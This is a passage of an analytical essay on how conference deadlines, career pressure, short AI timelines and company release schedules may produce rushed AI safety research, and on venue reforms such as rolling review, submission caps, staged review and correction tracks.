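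The second is harder to judge. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Their work was also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, according to iSchools, a network of information schools. This is a real penalty, but far from losing everything. The same account describes a survey in which 877 structural biologists overestimated both how likely they were to be beaten, which they put at 27%, and how much it would hurt them. NeurIPS requires reviewers to ignore very recent competing work, which should soften the penalty further. If machine learning researchers exaggerate the danger as biologists do, some of their haste is a mistake even from a selfish point of view.

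Structural biologists publish in journals, which have no field-wide submission deadline. So competition can produce hurried, lower-quality work without a deadline, and removing conference deadlines wouldn't necessarily end the rush. The study can't show whether a deadline would have made things worse.

Biology also gives a reason to care about rushed work even when somebody later fixes it. Better versions eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and scientists usually had to start again from a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A missing seed takes much less work to fix if the authors release working code. If they don't, or if the experiment used a company's private model, the next team is closer to having to start again, as the biologists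 did.

### Careers and the pressure to be fast

Computing preprints offer a rough test of whether deadlines cause the haste, because researchers can post them on any day of the year. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction, most of them academics, about why they post papers early. The interviewees mentioned fear of being beaten to a result, competition for jobs, and the need to stand out among so many papers. One doctoral student said that people used to be able to spend a year making a good problem solid, but now look for "low-hanging fruit" and do it fast. A researcher about to become an assistant professor wanted to get papers out, on arXiv or elsewhere, and start collecting citations.

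The people Zhou and colleagues asked feel hurried about preprints, which have no deadline. This suggests that careers and competition explain the haste better than deadlines do. But Zhou and colleagues didn't examine anyone's experiments. Many preprints are also conference submissions posted after the deadline, so it is hard to separate deadline pressure from the pressure of careers and competition.

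Researchers in software engineering, a neighbouring field, have similar complaints. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), a paper about the field's publishing problems, cites a survey of 280 researchers in which over 40% named reviewing or publishing as their greatest source of stress. More than 18% had written or co-written over 20 papers in three years, or about one every eight weeks. Someone writing papers at that rate will be short of time whatever the submission dates are.

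None of this shows that career pressure makes safety papers worse. A study could test this directly by comparing researchers' papers from the year before they look for a job with their papers from the year after they get one. It would have to account for researchers improving with practice.

### Short timelines

Celia Ford interviewed safety researchers about their distance from academia for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in December 2025. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said someone expecting a dramatic takeoff within two years might feel there was no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI.

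Hilton was describing a hypothetical person who would probably write no paper at all. Short timelines could therefore reduce the number of hurried conference papers, because the most impatient people wouldn't write them. Hobbhahn complains about the wait after submission. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) makes the same complaint and puts the time from submission to presentation at nearly seven months. But a team can post a preprint on the day it submits, so the wait doesn't have to delay readers. The time it takes to write the paper is a better reason to avoid conferences.

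If short timelines lower standards, the effect should be visible in forum posts. In *zroe1's shortform*, a collection of short LessWrong posts, zroe1 reported trouble replicating several well-received safety papers. zroe1 called one, which forum readers had given a score of over 100, "mostly false" and said its good statistics came from a very specific test setup. zroe1 didn't name the papers, so nobody else can check the claim, and didn't say whether they were written for a conference.

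Forum authors also have career motives, since a popular post can lead to a grant, a collaborator or a job at a safety organisation. The ideal comparison group would be people who expect powerful AI soon and gain nothing from publishing, but there may be hardly any. It would be more practical to ask authors when they expect such AI and then compare the checks in their papers, among those who work on the same topic for the same type of employer. No such comparison seems to have been published.

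### Why high stakes might call for more care

Someone who believes timelines are short can also conclude that researchers shouldn't rush. The LessWrong essay *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest*, by someone who works in AI safety, starts with Hwang Woo-suk, the Korean scientist who claimed in 2005 to have made stem cells matched to 11 patients. Investigators found that the data for all 11 came from two samples. The essayist thinks Hwang began as a capable scientist and couldn't bear to disappoint the patients who were counting on him. The essayist worries that safety researchers could let their standards slip for equally good reasons.

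The essay's examples are much more ordinary than fraud. One researcher accepts code from an AI model without reading it properly. Another sees a failed test run with slightly suspicious results and doesn't flag it, because the deadline for releasing the model is close and such tests are often buggy. The essayist argues that if time really is short, misleading results will waste some of it, and researchers should be willing to say they can't do something yet.

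One reader objected that the examples were more about honesty than quality, and that very rough work may be the right choice in an emergency. Another pointed out that ten quick papers give ten chances of finding something important, and that someone can then carefully replicate the best one.

Whether ten quick papers are better than one careful one depends on how easily readers can tell which of the ten are good. Suppose two of the ten report real effects and the other eight report flukes that look just as convincing. If each replication takes a month, a team checking the papers in random order will need 3.7 months on average to reach the first real effect. If the authors had said which results rested on one seed, the team might know where to start. The case for speed is strongest when authors say plainly what they skipped, which takes almost no time. The essay and its critics seem to agree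 on this point.

### Company releases and cheap papers

The suspicious test run in the essay is unrelated to NeurIPS. A company that tests a model before release has its own deadline. A late conference paper sets its authors back a few months, while a late safety test forces someone to choose between delaying a product and releasing it with less evidence. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim objects that the companies make the final decision on what to release and when. This also means they can move their deadline, which NeurIPS authors can't do.

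Researchers outside the companies follow the same calendar to some extent. Transformer describes young safety researchers publishing work in step with the latest model releases. Inside the companies, internal review can also slow publication. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and posts, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, not rigour. A team that has to clear such a review before a conference deadline would have to finish its experiments earlier, and the review would not improve the science.

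If model launches cause haste, safety reports published with a new model should have fewer repeated tests than the same company's other research. Repeated tests would be fairly easy to count where the reports give enough detail. The evidence so far is that technical reports on new models rarely mention a second training run, but the cost of training could explain this just as well as haste.

AI tools are a different kind of cause, because they affect how many papers people write as well as how quickly they write each one. Raffel and Zhong both link the flood of submissions partly to these tools. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), about research done mostly by AI agents, argues that people were deterred from writing up a boring idea when it took six months, but aren't now that it takes a weekend. The main risk it describes is a flood of papers that are technically correct and dull.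 If that is right, the tools would lower the average paper's importance more than its reliability.

Coding agents could help make papers more reliable. An agent that writes code quickly can also set up three baselines overnight, as long as the team has the GPUs to run them. But *Vibe Researching* warns that researchers who hoped for more time to think may find that others expect more papers from them. An author who goes from two papers a year to six has no more time for each, even with an agent's help.

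*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) argues that there is a surge of overlapping review articles that give little insight and use up reviewers' time. These articles show that bad papers aren't always rushed, since reviews need no experiments and so can't run short of GPU time before a deadline.

### Should safety researchers write for conferences at all?

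David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia should write up their work properly and send it to machine learning venues. Transformer reports that he had heard three reasons for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and none of them wanted to.

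Krueger thought researchers who didn't publish proper papers were giving up a lot, because a paper could reach experts they had never met at a time when more of the field was taking safety seriously. He suggested making funding depend on work that outsiders can read and assess. He also noted, in what he called a cynical remark, that staying unpublished protects researchers from more skilled competitors who might show that their work is wrong.

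Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on neuroscience, replied that papers take a lot of time, and that whether they are worth it depends on the person and the project. He thought that getting results into a conference would cut some people's useful work by half or more, especially if it changed what they chose to study. At that point he had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He believed his posts and conversations had reached far more neuroscientists than papers written in the same time would have.

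One answer to Byrnes is that authors do all the work of writing a paper while other people get most of the benefit, so individuals will publish too little even if each of them judges the effort correctly. Another is that few people are as good as he is at finding an outside audience. But neither answer requires a conference. A careful preprint also gives outsiders something to read and build on, and the authors can finish it when the experiments are done. A preprint has no guaranteed reviewers, but three or four reviewers will miss many faults anyway.

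Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, has argued for *attending* conferences, which doesn't require a paper. He guessed that they contain two or three times as much relevant work on current AI systems as the safety forums. He recommends reading all the titles in a session, then the promising abstracts, then visiting the remaining posters. Asking an author a question can expose a hidden assumption in under a minute, and authors tend to be franker in person about what failed. He also sees mainstream researchers as a sort of control group, because an idea gains some independent support when they reach it without having read the forums.

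Some experienced researchers were less keen. One replied that most of the value of a conference comes from meeting people, and that a large share of the papers won't replicate or will never be useful. Still, a safety researcher who takes Kulveit's advice gets much of the outside contact that Krueger wanted, without having to finish anything by 6 May.

### What deadlines are good for

Krueger's third reason, that everyone was too busy and nobody wanted to write, is also the best argument for deadlines. Writing up results is duller than starting another experiment, so researchers can keep putting it off. A deadline the team can't move forces them to write. It also gets co-authors to set aside the same two weeks, which is hard to arrange when they work for different organisations.

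Hill and Stein's data offer limited evidence of what happens when the pressure to publish is weak. University and industry scientists wrote a paper about 83% of their structures, while the publicly funded groups did so for only 19%. The comparison doesn't test the effect of deadlines, because neither group had one, and the funded groups weren't trying to write papers. The funded groups also shared their data sooner, an average of 0.6 years after collecting it, compared with 1.7 years for the other scientists. A safety team with no reason to write a paper might likewise post its code and a short note within weeks, leaving readers to work out how far to trust the result.

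Hill and Stein don't recommend less competition overall. They note that competition can make people work harder and share results promptly, and that they measured only one of its costs. Deadlines can have much the same benefits. They may also make a comparison fairer if a team stops in May instead of spending three more months tuning its own method.

The benefit of a deadline is hard to measure because unfinished projects leave no paper to count. Someone could follow a group of safety projects from the start, some aimed at a conference and some at a rolling journal, and record how many reach readers within a year and how many seeds and tuned baselines each one has. If the conference projects finished more often but with less evidence, readers could weigh the two effects against each other. Counting only finished projects could make a rolling journal look better than it is, because the count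 would leave out people who don't finish without a deadline.

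## Which changes to the submission system reduce hurried papers?

Organisers can change when authors submit, how many papers they can submit, what evidence they have to show, or what happens when somebody finds a mistake later. Conferences and journals have recently tried or proposed all four, mostly to save reviewers' time. Any effect on hurried work would be a by-product, and nobody seems to have measured it directly.

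### Taking away the date

The clearest evidence that deadlines increase submissions comes from research grants. In 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) dropped the deadlines for four earth-science programmes and let researchers apply at any time. *Science* magazine reported in April 2016 that 327 proposals had arrived in the 11 months since the change, compared with 804 in 2014. At that rate a full year would bring about 357, or 56% fewer than in 2014.

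We can't tell from these counts whether the remaining proposals were better. Perhaps the missing half were rushed applications that nobody would have written without a deadline. Some may have been good ideas that people kept putting off. The long-term drop may also be smaller than the drop in the first year without a deadline, because people who would have applied that spring could wait until the next one.

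The nearest equivalent for papers is TMLR, a journal that reviews submissions as they arrive. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a paper gets an editor within a week and then at least three reviewers, and its authors can revise it during the discussion. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an audit, found a median decision time of about 45 days, compared with 141 days for NeurIPS in 2026. The rejection rate was about 28% whether authors waited 15 days or more than 100.

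Rolling submission greatly reduces the delay from running one more experiment. If the monitor team needs ten more days for its extra seeds, it submits to TMLR ten days later, whereas at NeurIPS it would lose 20 weeks. TMLR's standards should also help. Reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would want to know the result, and a paper that meets both criteria should be accepted even if its contribution is modest. If running three seeds reduced the team's lead from ten points to four, the paper could still be publishable, provided it claimed no more than the runs support.

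That last advantage may disappear. In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), TMLR's editors announce that from January 2027 they will expect much more ambitious projects, because AI now does so much of the routine work. They suggest, for example, that interpretability research include user-facing tools and that benchmark papers include studies with human participants. Even without a deadline, authors will have more to finish, and a team might well build the tool before running its experiments with a fifth random seed.

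Rolling submission hasn't kept the number of papers down either. The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) reports around 150 submissions a month, up from roughly 100 a month the year before. TMLR had to close to new papers from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, and six months later it introduced quotas. So the NSF result may not apply to papers, perhaps because researchers still need publications when there is no deadline.

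The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) is the most recent journal to switch to rolling submission, which it did in October. It used to review all its papers after a single yearly deadline and present them at its own conference. Its editors say that when all papers arrive together, they have to assign reviewers by availability and not always by expertise. They now aim to decide on each paper within eight weeks: one to find an editor, two to find reviewers, three for the reviews, and two for approvals.

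The conference still happens once a year, though, and authors who want to present in 2027 will need to have a paper accepted by about May. The editors warn that they may miss their target if submissions spike eight to ten weeks before then. Some authors will presumably still rush to meet the May date, but missing it matters less than missing a conference deadline because the journal can still publish the paper in its next quarterly volume. The editors can also make authors wait six months before resubmitting a rejected paper, which gives them a reason not to submit a half-finished draft. There are no results yet on whether this system reduces hurried papers.

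ACL Rolling Review, despite its name, has a fixed submission date for each round, the latest on 12 October. Missing a date matters less when there are several a year, but having several didn't prevent the surge in May.

Researchers may still avoid journals because they want an audience and a conference on their CV. The journal track at NeurIPS offers both. The 88 papers chosen for 2026 include 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*, as well as papers from TMLR. A few appear from their titles to concern safety, including one on detecting malicious prompts and another on how researchers identify circuits inside models. But the track is tiny compared with the main track, and authors can't be sure of a place. A TMLR paper, for example, needs a certification that depends partly on whether its reviewers and editor think it suits a conference.

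### Limiting how many papers people submit

Limiting how many papers each author can submit should give each paper more of that author's time. For 2027, ICLR introduced a limit of 20 submissions per author, of which at most one can have no qualified reviewer among its authors. Qualified reviewers must have already published a paper at a major conference in machine learning or a related field.

The first limit affects hardly anyone. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and none had more than 20 accepted. The organisers say it is hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but worried that a stricter limit on short notice would hurt junior researchers whose supervisors put their names on every paper the group produces.

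The second limit, which allows each author only one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors, affects more people. About 20% of the 2026 submissions, or roughly 3,900, had no such reviewer. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Around 40% of the 3,900, or about 1,600 papers (8% of all submissions), had authors who submitted several such papers. The rule would have blocked fewer than 1,600, because each author may keep one.

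Researchers can get around the second limit by adding a qualified co-author who did none of the work. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that they have created an incentive for such "gift authorships" and ask people to report them. The cap of 20 is partly meant to stop one professor from being added as an author to hundreds of papers.

ICLR hasn't published results for 2027, and decisions aren't due until 16 December. The only early figure is the 60,000 submissions that Hiemstra reported, about three times the 2026 total. The limits didn't stop the surge, though there might have been even more papers without them. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, has a similar pair of rules in its *2027 Author Guidelines*, with a cap of 25.

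A limit of one paper does not reduce submissions from people who planned to submit only one. This was the main problem at ACL Rolling Review, where 38% of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record, most of whom submitted a single paper. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) therefore ties the number of papers to the number of reviewers. Each submission must name a qualified person who will review for that round, and one person can cover at most two submissions, which may mean up to ten reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. Each author may also submit at most 20 papers per round, including no more than five as first author.

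The named reviewer must vouch that the paper is ready for a top conference. The reviewer doesn't have to be an author, so a friend could sign without reading the paper, but the organisers can penalise or ban people who repeatedly endorse poor papers. If they enforce this, someone other than the first author will have a reason to ask about problems such as a missing baseline before the deadline. The policy took effect in October and has no reported results.

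TMLR gives each author an annual budget instead. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, set out the formula, which charges each author less when a paper has more authors. With a authors, each one pays

cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

The journal starts everyone with a budget of 2 and chooses p so that someone who always works in groups of nine can submit nine papers a year, which makes p about 0.54. The last column below uses a standard model in which the lead author of an a-author paper gets 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a) of the credit.

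| Authors per paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Lead author's total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 3.2 |

If the monitor team has five members, its paper counts as 0.32 toward each member's annual budget, and each could join five more five-author papers that year. TMLR doubles the budget of anyone who reviews or edits for it.

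The table also shows that researchers can benefit from padding their author lists. A researcher who adds eight names to every solo paper can submit nine papers instead of two and collect about 60% more credit. Shah acknowledges that padding can help whenever p is below 1, and TMLR accepted that risk to be generous to large groups. Padding works only with co-authors who have unused budget, because a nine-author paper uses about 2 units of the group's combined budget (9 × 0.22). A group of nine active researchers could submit 18 solo papers but only nine joint ones. TMLR's rules also require every author to have made a substantial contribution.

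TMLR's budget seems the most likely of these limits to discourage ordinary authors from rushing. A rejected paper still uses up budget, even if the editors never send it to reviewers, and a revised version counts as a new submission. Someone who submits a single-seed draft to see what happens therefore has less budget left for later papers. At ICLR, an author with three papers and an experienced supervisor can submit all three unfinished without penalty under either limit.

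### Giving fewer papers a full review

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) argue in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that such limits save little work and that conferences should instead change how they judge papers. They put NeurIPS 2026 at 30,709 submissions, well below Raffel's figure of around 40,000. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, reviewing these submissions takes about 184,000 hours, three-quarters of which go to papers that NeurIPS rejected.

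They compared the options by simulation. Each paper in their model has a true quality, and each review sees that quality plus random noise. If v is the variance of the noise relative to that of quality, the average scores of two separate committees with k reviewers each will have a correlation of

1 / (1 + v/k)

In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between two committees' scores for the same papers was 0.55. With three reviewers per committee, that gives v = 2.45, meaning that the variance from noise in a single review is 2.45 times the variance in quality between papers.

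The proposed alternative has three stages. Of every 1,000 submissions, an AI system first turns back 200 for basic errors or unclear writing. It then drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence in a fixed format, and the paper's authors correct and approve the draft. One author from each submission ranks summaries in sets of ten, and 20 people rank each paper. The top 300 papers then get three full reviews each, in which reviewers check whether the paper supports the claims in its summary, and the conference accepts 245.

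The rankings take 1,600 hours at one hour per set of ten, and the full reviews take 1,800. The total is 3,400 hours, compared with 6,000 under the present system.

| In the simulation | Present system | ICLR's new-author limit | Staged review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per paper written | 6.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Papers in the top 3% that get in | 91% | 89% | 99% |
| Share of papers the limit blocks | – | 3.6% | – |

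Staged review also made decisions less random. When Arbuzov and colleagues reran it with new reviewers, about 73% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with about half under the current system.

The gain from staged review comes from averaging 20 quick judgements instead of three slow ones, so it depends on how good the quick ones are. The main simulation assumes that ranking a summary for six minutes is as informative as a two-hour review, and that readers drawn from the submissions are as good as today's reviewers. Nobody has measured either, but there is a lot of room for error. In the simulation, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% is accepted 74% of the time under today's system and 95.5% under staged review. The second figure falls to 86% if the rankings are three times as noisy as assumed, and to today's level if all the readers' judgements are six times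 as noisy. A very poor AI check could do more damage. If it is eight times as noisy as assumed, the very best papers do worse than they do now.

The comparison probably understates the benefit of the limits. In the model, new authors are as able as everyone else, so the papers that ICLR's rule blocks are about as good as those it lets through. In ICLR's own data, though, papers without a qualified reviewer were accepted at half the usual rate, even after the desk rejections. The model also contains no low-effort papers, which the limits were meant to stop. Each paper's quality is fixed before anyone decides whether to submit it, so the simulation can't show whether an author who writes two papers instead of six writes better ones.

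A bigger difficulty with hurried work is that the proposal defines quality as whatever readers agree on. A summary of the monitor paper that reports 90% against 80% will rank above an honest one that reports 84% against 80%, and 20 readers will agree on that ranking. Nobody examines the experiments closely until the last stage, when reviewers can remove a paper with a confirmed flaw but the earlier rankings still largely determine the outcome. The fixed format could help if it required teams to state the number of seeds and how many settings they tried for each baseline. These details would be easy to add, but they aren't among the four parts in the proposal.

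Staged review would also leave most authors with less advice. A team whose paper is rejected at the summary stage gets the AI report and its average place in the rankings, but no written review in which a reviewer could ask for more seeds. Arbuzov and colleagues accept this drawback. They haven't tested the system against people who rank their rivals low or oversell their own work in their summaries.

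### Asking for evidence before review

A conference can require more from papers without changing its deadline or reviewers. For example, the NeurIPS checklist includes a question on error bars, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a reason. The instructions allow them to answer "no" for a good reason, such as the amount of computing required.

The checklist question makes it harder for teams to leave out that they did only one run. But most teams probably fill in the checklist at the end, when they can report having one seed but can't run a second. They can also answer "yes" without doing more runs. If the monitor team tested on 500 conversations, it could calculate an error bar from the number of conversations alone, without retraining the monitor. The instructions ask authors to state which kind of variation their error bars cover, so an attentive reviewer could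 notice that these don't cover variation between training runs.

No published study seems to have compared the checklist answers about error bars with what the papers contain. This would be fairly easy, because accepted papers appear with their checklists. Someone could draw 200 safety papers whose authors answered "yes" and count how many repeated the training and how many only measured sampling error.

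Feedback before the deadline gives authors a chance to act on it. Google's AI tool was open to ICLR authors from 11 to 18 September, with papers due on the 25th. In the week between the tool closing and the deadline, the monitor team's eight GPUs could complete 28 runs, enough for two more seeds of every method on every model. The team would need a nearly complete draft by 18 September to benefit, so the tool works a little like an earlier, voluntary deadline. The tool also prompted new experiments at ICML, and Andreas and colleagues report that 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. None of these figures compares papers that went through the tool with similar papers that didn't.

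TMLR is trying its own checks on submissions. Since July 2026, each submission is supposed to receive one AI-generated review of soundness only, alongside the human reviews. An editor also invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for desk rejection, and TMLR reports that most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their work. That sample is too small and unrepresentative to show how common this is. From January, an automated system will interview some authors before their submissions get a full review. Interviews should catch people who never read their own paper, but a careful student who ran out of time would pass easily.

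The TMLR editors also recommend a way to stop authors from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. A team that uses a language model to label or judge data can register its plan before the next model comes out, then run the plan on that model. The team can't have chosen its method to suit the new model's answers, because they didn't exist when it registered the plan. The team has to wait for a release, so this approach suits a journal better than a conference with a deadline in May.

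### Correcting papers after publication

Some faults will get through any review, so how a venue handles them after publication matters. TMLR's editors can retract a paper and attach a notice to it if its findings turn out to be wrong, even through an honest mistake. Authors who correct a paper list significant changes in a section at the end, and the old versions stay public.

Conferences have much weaker arrangements for correcting papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest ones have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and generally leave corrections to the authors. Someone who finds a fault can post a comment or write a blog post, but few people may see it. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but described the problem only on Twitter because a paper about it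 would have earned no credit. In another, a critique in the online journal *Distill* had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

One proposal is for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier work. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it addresses a central claim of the original paper, and how influential that paper was. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the two papers. A critique wouldn't need to show that a result fails to replicate, because an experiment can be repeatable and still rest on an unrealistic assumption.

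Main tracks already accept some critiques, and a separate track for them might attract petty or hostile ones. Critiques can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that claimed to have broken a defence against adversarial inputs, then had to revise the claim after finding errors in its own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a trial of the track but have no results yet.

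A track like this might make authors more careful if they expected someone to check their work. That would be a reasonable expectation for a famous paper but not for most others, because reviewers would favour critiques of influential work. The proposal would also put critiques on the conference's existing timetable, so critics would be writing for a deadline too, although they could choose which one. Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer than the few weeks reviewers get.

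### Safety work outside the conferences

Very few of these changes affect company reports or forum posts. Their authors already choose when to publish, can write as many as they like, and fill in a checklist only if their employer has one. The proposed refutations track is for critiques of work published at machine learning conferences, so it would not cover critiques of a company's safety report unless organisers widened the rules.

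*Research paper overload* (Lemire, 2026) describes a new cap of two submissions a month on the preprint server arXiv, which *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) also discusses. The cap still allows 24 papers a year, more than most people could write with care, so it will mainly stop mass production. It may also push some of that output onto personal websites and forums, where nobody checks papers before they are posted.

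TMLR accepts reproductions of published results or claims, so an outside team could retest the main finding of a company report and get the result reviewed, if the company had released enough information. It also accepts work that has already appeared in non-archival form, such as a preprint or a workshop paper. A researcher who posts a rough result on LessWrong in March could, but only if they wanted to, repeat the experiment with the missing random seeds over the summer and submit the full version in August, or in October if the runs took longer.

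Raffel has suggested a conference without submissions, at which a committee would invite speakers who had published important work in the past year or so. Hiemstra has also floated the idea of inviting all the speakers. If the committee counted reports and posts as publications, which Raffel doesn't specify, their authors could earn the same recognition as everyone else without writing to a deadline. Other people would also have had a year to try to repeat the results. However, a committee choosing from memory would probably favour well-known laboratories, and a student with a job application due in the spring would still need something to show for the year.
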